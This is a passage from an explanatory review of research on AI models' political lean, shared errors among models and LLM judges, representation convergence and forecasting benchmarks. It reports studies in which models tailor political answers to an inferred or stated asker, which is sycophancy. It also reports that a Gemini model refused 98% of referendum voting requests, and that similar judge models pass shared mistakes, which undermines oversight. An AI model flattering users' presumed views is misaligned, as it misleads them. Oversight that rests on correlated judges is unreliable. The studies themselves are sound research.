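Noise widens the spread of answers without moving their average, so it weakens the claim that people vary much more than models but doesn't affect the finding that models lean one way. Relative to the balanced answers, the models' English answers lean secular and self-expressive. The models lean this way by default but can write other answers when prompted. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary answers from a single model included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival one. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

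The lean also depends on language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival answers. People's preferences varied much less, with similar distributions in all five countries, although the same axes separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were about everyday matters, while the survey asks about God, abortion and national pride. Noise could also have hidden differences within each country, but not a large difference between the averages of 3,000 people. For everyday requests, then, the language a model answers in may matter more than which of these countries supplies the human baseline.

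### What the centre of the Political Compass stands for

Many studies of political lean use the Political Compass, an online test in which respondents choose one of four levels of agreement with each of 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". The website then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Models usually land in the left-libertarian quarter, but the origin (0, 0) is not necessarily the political middle.

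In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the weights in the website's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47.

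With these weights, the origin is the average result of answering at random. Nobody calibrated it to a population, and Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision to the statements or weights since the test appeared in 2001. Some disputes from that time are now largely settled, newer ones are missing, and the middle of one country's politics may be far from the middle of another's. A model that scores −4 on the economic axis chose more left-coded answers than random guessing would, but the score doesn't show whether the model is to the left of voters in Texas, Sweden or India.

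A score near the centre also does not show that a model is moderate. Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, varying the wording and format across 300 combinations. Most models leaned left-libertarian on average. The smallest scored near the centre, perhaps because their answers barely depended on what the statements said. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the results considerably.

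*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) classified 36 of the statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a tendency to agree moves a respondent's score to the right rather than towards the centre. Models still score on the left, which makes it harder to dismiss their left-wing answers as a product of the test.

### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 real votes

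The positions of a parliament's members can be used to define the political centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament. The answers came from Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. The analysis used 67 questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

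All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the average member. They tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. More than half broke this pattern somewhere, most often by agreeing most with the Green Liberals, who are nearer the centre. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably. Average agreement was 92.3% among the leading models from 19 families, compared with 88.6% among politicians of the same party.

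Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. The main test gave them the German summary from the official voters' booklet. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these requests, which left eight models. The baseline was now each party's official recommendation to vote yes or no, instead of politicians' answers.

On these referenda, the models agreed most with Die Mitte and the FDP, parties of the centre and centre-right. The exception was Claude, which agreed most with the Green Liberals on both the referenda and the questionnaire. The rank correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it is negative when agreement falls towards the right. It averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, and it rose for all eight models. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage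 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda.

The change in order is more informative than the drop in agreement with the left. On the questionnaire's four-point scale, "rather yes" against "yes" counts as about 94% agreement, while a yes-or-no vote counts as either full agreement or none. The fall of 37 percentage points for the Social Democrats is therefore partly an effect of the scale. But the change of scale alone can't explain why agreement became higher with the centre than with the left.

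Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models support progressive principles but are cautious about actual bills. Grok and Mistral fit the caution part of this explanation well. Grok voted yes only three times out of 48 and Mistral eight times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Since left-wing parties recommend change more often, a model that rejects almost everything will look closer to the centre-right, even if its votes don't depend on whether a proposal is progressive or conservative.

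But the contrast between principle and practice is less clear than it appears. A minimum wage of 4,000 francs is already quite concrete, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, while the main referendum prompts did not. The two tests also covered different policies. Presenting the same policy to a model both as a questionnaire item and as a bill would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject.

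Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 97.9% of the time, and its training data may have included news reports of the results. Memory could explain the change in party agreement, though Barmettler argues otherwise. A model that repeated the results would agree with each party exactly as often as that party had been on the winning side, and would look centrist if centrist parties won most often. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the majority on votes held after a model's release, but two of the models had only eight such votes each. Memory can't explain Grok's results, however, because it matched the majority only 60.4% of the time.

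Language changed the votes as well. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the referenda, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh requests. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian and 65% in German. These differences did not match those between real French- and German-speaking voters. For such models, the lean varies with the language used, even when it is measured against one country's parties.

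### The politics of the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel used supporters of the two main American parties as their baseline. They checked whether each of six models answered more like Democrats or Republicans on 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys run between 2017 and 2021.

Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers into another, where work is the share of answers moved times the distance they move. Suppose a question has four ordered options and a model always picks the first. If 60% of Democrats choose the first option, 20% the second and 10% each of the others, the model's distance from Democrats is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the Republican shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, its distance from Republicans is 0.67, so the model counts as closer to Democrats on this question.

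When the models had no information about who was asking, they were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all the questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the range was 75% to 82%. How strong the lean looks therefore depends on which questions researchers count.

For the 500 most divisive questions, Törnberg and Schimmel then added an opening line such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, so every model moved to the Republican side. When the opening line described the asker as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. Measured by distance, the average move to the right was about eight times as large as the move to the left.

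Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models assume by default that the asker wants a left-leaning answer. In a follow-up with 30 very divisive questions, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity was not stated, the models chose the Democrat-favoured option 75% of the time and the Republican-favoured option 11% of the time. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models nearly always mentioned a researcher or pollster.

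The paper's own checks limit how much of the lean can be explained by models trying to please an imagined academic. The models placed the likely asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. Presenting the asker as "an ordinary American answering a survey" increased the distance from Democrats by only 0.035 on the 30 questions, compared with 0.47 when the asker was presented as a conservative Republican. If the models were mainly trying to please an academic, they should have given an ordinary American noticeably different answers.

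The models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably played some part, but they point out that the models that started furthest left moved the most to the right, which they take as a sign of adapting to an audience. An instruction to play a conservative could produce the same pattern if every model ended up in roughly the same place, because those that started furthest left would have to move the most. Whatever the reason, the audit shows that a stated political identity can reverse a model's answers, though the lean towards Democrats remains for users who reveal no politics.

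### Possible centres

Each possible centre answers a different question, and none suits every purpose.

| Centre | What "no lean" would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A national electorate | The model's answers match the country's average view | One model serves many countries, and opinion changes |
| The world population | The model's answers match the average person on Earth | That average may fit no country's politics |
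| Party positions | The model agrees equally with each side, or matches the average politician | Someone must decide how much each party counts |
| Expert opinion | The model follows the best evidence | Experts can't settle disagreements about values |
| Equal treatment | The model gives both sides equally good help | Someone must decide what the two sides are |
| Other models | The model is typical of its competitors | A lean that all models share disappears |

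The choice of weights can change the measured lean even within one of these rows. In Barmettler's study, Swiss People's Party members made up 32% of the politicians. If each of the six parties counted equally, that share would fall to 17% and the centre would probably move left, which would reduce the models' measured lean. Weights also matter in a world average, where India would count for more than four times as much as the United States.

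Researchers can also define the political centre by users' impressions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that a small change to the prompt could make many of the models seem more neutral. Users' impressions are useful to a company that wants people to trust its product, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who believes otherwise.

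Party positions are a sensible baseline for a voting guide, because voters have to choose between parties. A national electorate is a better baseline for judging whether a widely used chatbot might shift public opinion in one direction. On factual questions, the evidence should take priority over both.

### How companies and the US government define neutrality

AI companies have mostly defined neutrality by how a model treats its users, rather than by comparison with a chosen population. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, checks the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and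 refusing to answer without good reason. It gives a score from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias.

OpenAI defines the centre by a standard of conduct that it wrote itself. Two models that volunteered equally strong opinions, one left-wing and one right-wing, could get the same score. The test does show whether a question's slant affects the answer, and strongly worded liberal prompts drew the most biased answers. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, but this does not measure how far any of them are from the public.

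OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. The baseline is all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing views alike. It gives the model pairs of prompts that take opposite political positions, and a second model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. A model that defended one position at length and the other in a single sentence would score badly. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores for two newer models, 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

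Differences of one or two points mean little when changing the grader can shift scores by more. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that replacing Claude with GPT-5 as the grader on 250 prompts changed the results most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite answers that did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic also acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

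A model can score high on equal treatment and still lean left on a questionnaire. For example, it can write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, yet favor the increase when a researcher forces it to choose. The equal-treatment score matters more to someone who wants help with an argument, and the questionnaire result to someone who asks the model for its opinion.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out the US government's rules for the language models it buys. The first principle, truth-seeking, calls for accuracy, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must write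 both principles into new contracts for language models, as guidance from the Department of Energy (2026) confirms. National security systems are exempt, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

The two principles don't specify a population or a numerical limit. The rule on encoding judgements depends on what the developer intended, so an accidental lean might not break it, however large. A left-leaning score on the Political Compass wouldn't show a violation by itself, because the test doesn't measure intent.

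### Does harmlessness imply a lean?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that no harmless and honest model could be politically neutral. Developers commonly train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff says that harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which are mainly progressive concerns. Developers' guidelines omit values that conservatives tend to stress more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Honesty adds to the lean because an honest model must contradict people who deny climate change or the benefits of vaccines, and such denial is more common on the far right. On this view, the lean is a result of successful training, and Hagendorff cites evidence that it appears mostly when developers tune a model, not when it first learns from text.

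The argument from honesty is the stronger of the two. If one party's supporters reject a well-established fact more often, an accurate model will be further from them on that question, and a fair test should not penalise it for that. But the argument applies only to questions that evidence can settle. Many Political Compass statements are about values, such as "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold", and an honest model could agree or disagree with them.

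The argument from harmlessness relies on one view of what counts as harm, but left and right disagree about this. Someone who believes abortion kills a person sees it as a grave harm, and someone worried about crime may see lenient sentences the same way. A developer who trains a model to avoid harm has to decide how much weight to give each of these concerns. If the model leans left, the cause is that decision and not the aim of harmlessness itself. Hagendorff's point about the missing values supports this reply, because developers could add those values.

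The evidence also counts against the claim that a left lean is inevitable in every setting. Barmettler cites Ceron and colleagues (2024), who found left-leaning answers on welfare and the environment but right-leaning ones on law and order. The models Barmettler tested were closest to centrist parties on real referenda, and training a model to be cautious could make it suspicious of change at least as naturally as it could make it support the left. Hagendorff could answer that most of the questionnaires still show a left lean by default. That is true, but they define "left" relative to a particular parliament, electorate or quiz, which the aims of training don't determine. Even a lean that comes from honesty depends on who rejects the facts. In a country where the main conservative party accepts climate science, an honest answer about the climate would put a model no further from that party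 than from its rivals.

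## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models can share mistakes on questions that have right answers, whereas a shared political lean on questions of value is not a mistake. Shared mistakes matter because a second model used to check the first won't catch an error that both make. They also matter when many employers screen applicants with similar models, because one misjudgement can lead all of them to reject the same person.

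*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model picked at random. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked applicants by lottery, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75^20). Competent recruiters would also leave more people without interviews than a lottery would, because they would reject many of the same unsuitable applicants. Models can agree because they make the same errors or because they are right about the same things, and a simple count of agreements doesn't separate the two.

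### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two models have accuracies p1 and p2 and their errors are independent. Both are right on a share p1p2 of the questions, and both are wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2). If agreement means only that both are right or both are wrong, chance alone produces

expected = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate therefore agree on 82% of questions. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for comparing human raters, removes this part:

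kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a kappa of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. The table shows the calculation for two invented pairs of models.

| | Each model 90% accurate | Each model 60% accurate |
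|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 90% | 76% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 5% of questions | 28% of questions |
| Both wrong, if independent | 1% of questions | 16% of questions |

The less accurate pair agrees less often, but its errors overlap more, with a kappa of 0.50. When one of these models is wrong, the other is wrong too 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the more accurate pair.

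The order reverses again if we divide the rate of joint errors by the rate expected by chance. This ratio is 5 for the accurate pair and only 1.75 for the other. Kappa better measures how close two models are to being interchangeable. The ratio is more useful to an engineer who has assumed independent errors when estimating the risk that both models fail, because it is the factor by which that estimate is too low.

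### The same wrong answer

Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong but choose different answers, such as B and D. Kappa as defined above counts this as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) counts only identical answers as agreement. Its measure, CAPA, keeps the formula for kappa but multiplies the part of expected agreement that comes from both models being wrong by the chance that two wrong answers match, which is one in three with four options.

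With four options, expected agreement for the 60% pair falls from 52% to 41%. The corrected kappa is 0.59 if the two models always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and 0.27 if their wrong choices match only a third of the time. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that narrowly prefers B to C counts as similar to one that narrowly prefers C to B.

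Kim and colleagues used a simpler method, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They took the answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

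More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, one standard deviation of extra accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement, and a shared developer with 2 points. On Hugging Face, a shared developer mattered more, with 7 points compared with 1 for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five accuracy bands and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

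Guessing uniformly among the wrong answers is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that on every four-option question, three-quarters of all wrong answers go to one plausible option. Independent models would then match about 60% of the time when both are wrong, as the HELM models did. Mistakes in the answer key also raise agreement, because good models will choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong. These mistakes make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors, so they could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and that some questions are harder than others.

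### When the questions are hard

Differences in question difficulty can raise kappa even when neither model's errors depend on the other's. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Their overall accuracy is 60%, so the formula predicts 52% agreement by chance. But if their errors are independent within each group, they will agree on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, which gives a kappa of 0.38.

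In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) added question difficulty to the null comparison and re-analysed data from the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper on correlated errors.) They used item response theory, a method from school testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation between models shrank substantially. For some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative, only because the null comparison had changed.

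Goel and colleagues had also checked difficulty and found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. This helps to rule out difficulty as the cause of their trend between similarity and accuracy, but it doesn't resolve the objection about the overall level of similarity. In the invented example, kappa is zero within both the easy and the hard questions, but 0.38 for the whole test.

The correction has a serious weakness because Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails a question because all of them learned the same falsehood, the method treats the question as hard and doesn't count the shared error as correlation. To show this, they fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, and those models seemed hardly correlated. As they added models from other developers, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They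 also proved that a null comparison with enough adjustable parts can explain away any pattern of agreement.

They conclude that the HELM data are not enough to tell whether those models share errors beyond what difficulty explains. In the Hugging Face data, however, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths, so some of the shared error seems to come from shared origins.

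People could provide an outside measure of difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that human raters were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The order was reversed for 18 models, which scored 98% on mathematics and 83% on images. The two groups answered different sets of questions, all originally written to make models fail, so only the order is comparable. The reversal still suggests that some questions are especially hard for models. A correction for difficulty based on models' own answers would hide shared weaknesses that a human checker could catch.

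The cause of a joint failure hardly matters to someone deciding whether one model can check another. The check fails whenever both models do, even if the only reason is that the question is hard. Correcting for difficulty is more useful for deciding how to reduce joint failures, because using models from more developers helps only if the errors come from something that developers do differently.

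### Models as judges

Developers and researchers now use language models to grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, using the same models' multiple-choice answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

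In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was clearly better on the multiple-choice version, where it scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with the one it would give, so it will pass any mistake that it would have made itself. This could produce the result even if the judge had no preference for its own family.

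The same mechanism explains a pattern that Kim and colleagues found when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge model overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. If k judges' errors have an average correlation r, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. As with the leaderboards, differences in item difficulty could explain part of that gap.

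Newer judges also make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on a benchmark for judges, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. But a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok scored 0.933, while a panel that included open-weight judges scored 0.915, so the lower correlation did not make up for weaker judges.

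Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated quantities spanning many orders of magnitude. Averaging their answers did not reduce their bias, but would have cut it by a factor of nearly four if their errors had been independent. Errors had an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, but a few extreme quantities inflated that figure. Measures less sensitive to extremes gave 0.60 to 0.69. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, and dropping those items changed the results little.

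### How much error do people share?

All these figures use independent errors as the baseline, but people's errors aren't independent either. People learn from the same schools and fall for the same tricks. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) tested people alongside an earlier kind of AI, networks that recognise objects in pictures. Both sorted the same images into 16 categories, and the people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The paper uses the term "error consistency" for kappa when it compares patterns of right and wrong answers.

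On 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people, 0.71 between two networks of quite different design, and about 0.07 between either network and a person. People shared errors well beyond chance, but the networks shared many more, so the networks' agreement was high whether the baseline is independence or the agreement between people. However, the networks had all learned from the same collection of images, while no two people have had the same visual experience.

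The nearest equivalent for language models is *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), which compares the votes of 32 models with the full distribution of human answers. The questions are ones on which people often disagree, such as whether one sentence follows from another. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a perfect panel would divide its votes in the same way. A small random sample of people would not match these shares exactly, but its expected squared error halves each time the sample doubles in size. Li and colleagues calculated how many people would have the same expected error as the 32 models.

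Across three sets of questions, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people. Adding any number of similar models would have raised this only to between 2.4 and 4.0. When Li and colleagues instead matched models to people by how varied their errors were, the same panels were equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people. The equivalent number of people therefore depends on what the panel is for, but it is far below 32 on either measure.

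This baseline favours people because the random people are drawn from the same distribution that serves as the target, so their errors can't all be in the same direction. If the target were a correct answer, misconceptions common among people would count against them too, as they did with the images.

Models seem to compare much better with people when each model is assessed separately. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. In the seven studies with more reliable labels, agreement between people averaged 0.61 on a chance-corrected scale. Excluding the oldest model, agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, agreement between people was only 0.28, and agreement between the same models and people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

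A model can pass this test and still add little to a panel. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), models that graded answers to riddles agreed with human graders nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the models shared about two-thirds of their errors. No comparable figure exists for people, because the human grades defined what counted as an error. The models' overlap is similar to the finding on creativity tests, where individual models matched people but models varied less as a group.

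Language models also seem to share more errors with people than the image networks did. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares language models' answers with people's on everyday reasoning problems that many people get wrong. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, one model's answers correlated with individual people's as strongly as people's did with each other. The tasks and measures differ too much from those used with the image networks in 2020 to show a trend. But where a model makes the same mistakes as people, a human checker offers less protection than the image results suggest.

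A human baseline borrowed from other research is much weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models that forecast 568 events, and compares it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and the choice of questions strongly affects the correlation. For example, two forecasters who gave every yes-or-no event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on every event. Judging how unusual 0.77 is would require human forecasts of the same 568 events.

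### Do models share an internal picture of the world?

Models might make the same mistakes because they organise information in the same way. For each input, a model computes long lists of numbers, called representations, which work like the embeddings used to compare answers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that these representations become more alike as models grow, even when one model is trained on images and another on text. It proposes that the models are approaching one shared statistical model of reality.

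The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it finds the ten other pictures whose representations in an image model are closest to that picture's. It then does the same for the captions, using a language model. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of representations, including the distances between them.

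*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size alone can raise these similarity scores. Larger models have longer lists of numbers, which increases chance similarity on the measures of overall arrangement. They also have more layers, the successive stages of computation. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers increases the chance of a high score by luck.

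To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer matched the pictures, and redid the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. If that threshold is 0.2, a raw score of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

The correction lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall arrangement and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

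Even when two models share neighbours, they may agree only on broad categories. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two models can both pick it because nothing else is similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the agreement score based on ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two image models, kept their agreement as the set grew.

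As a multiple of chance, the overlap rose from about 14 times to thousands of times, because chance overlap is tiny in such a large set. This shows that image and language models have something in common. But Koepke and colleagues are right that it can't show convergence on one representation, since identical representations would have the same neighbours in a set of any size. When they counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, agreement held steady as the set grew, which suggests that the models agree on roughly which items belong together but not on the closest matches.

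Whether better language models still come closer to image models depends partly on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off among recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* When they used Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, the correlation between a language model's ability and the neighbours it shared with image models was 0.46. With careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics benchmark were not significantly correlated with shared neighbours.

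Herbst and colleagues also give reference points other than chance. With good captions, separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3, higher than some well-known models trained to match images with text. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But these tests used 1,024 pairs, so they don't address the objection about larger sets.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers one argument that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The study linked all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of connections. The networks of image and language models overlapped more as the models became more capable, even after the correction for chance. But such a network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the overlap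 consists mostly of those links. The remaining shared links were more common than chance predicts, but were not shown to increase with model size.

The remaining convergence is that image and language models increasingly agree about which things are broadly alike. The evidence that they also match in distances or fine detail is weak. Even full agreement would not show how often two chatbots give the same wrong answer, because models with different internal structures can behave alike, as studies cited by Koepke and colleagues have found.

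## Do AI systems forecast as well as the best human forecasters?

Forecasting is a cleaner test than most, because neither people nor models can have memorised the answer to a question about next month, and both can answer it on the same day. On the best-known benchmark, the best humans were clearly ahead in 2024, modestly ahead in 2025 and probably level with the best AI system by July 2026. AI systems improved a great deal in those two years, but the people had made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. A later analysis of the same benchmark could not show that any forecaster, human or AI, was better than the market price.

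### Scoring a forecast, and why crowds do well

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a probability and what happened. If f is the forecast, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

Brier score = (f − o)²

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and perfect foresight scores 0. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is a natural baseline. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe, which encourages honesty.

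Now suppose that three people put the chance of an event at 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. They score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, or 0.117 on average. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the three score 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81, or 0.517 on average, and the average forecast scores 0.49. It does better than the typical member by 0.027 either way, because

crowd's Brier score = members' average Brier score − variance of their forecasts

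where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The more the members disagree, the more they gain from averaging. The crowd doesn't beat every member. The person who said 90% did best when the event happened, and the person who said 50% did best when it didn't. But over many questions, few people are on the right side of the crowd often enough to beat it.

The formula holds exactly for the average forecast. A group's median forecast, the middle one, usually does well for the same reason, though it can score worse than the average member on a particular question. So when a chart has a single line for "humans", it matters whether that line shows a typical person's score or the score of a group's combined forecast.

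### ForecastBench in 2024

Superforecasters are people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 39 of them with 500 members of the public and 17 language models. The two human groups answered 200 questions, with each person assigned 20. Each question got about 49 answers from the public and about eight from superforecasters, and the benchmark scores each group's median answer.

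Half the score comes from dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month. The other half comes from market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. These are taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting sites that combine their users' predictions. Each market question comes with the current market price or combined prediction. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar amounts to a forecast of 36%.

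The table gives the Brier scores. The last column is recalculated from the published scores, with each of the 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts weighted equally.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Equal weight for each type | Equal weight for each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
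| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.133 |

Superforecasters led on both types of question, statistics and events, so they would have ranked first under any weighting of the two. The public and Claude were practically tied in the published ranking, but Claude, which did better than the public on statistics and worse on events, would have been well ahead if every forecast had counted equally. Claude had also seen the market prices. The best model without them scored 0.136.

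### How the verdict changed

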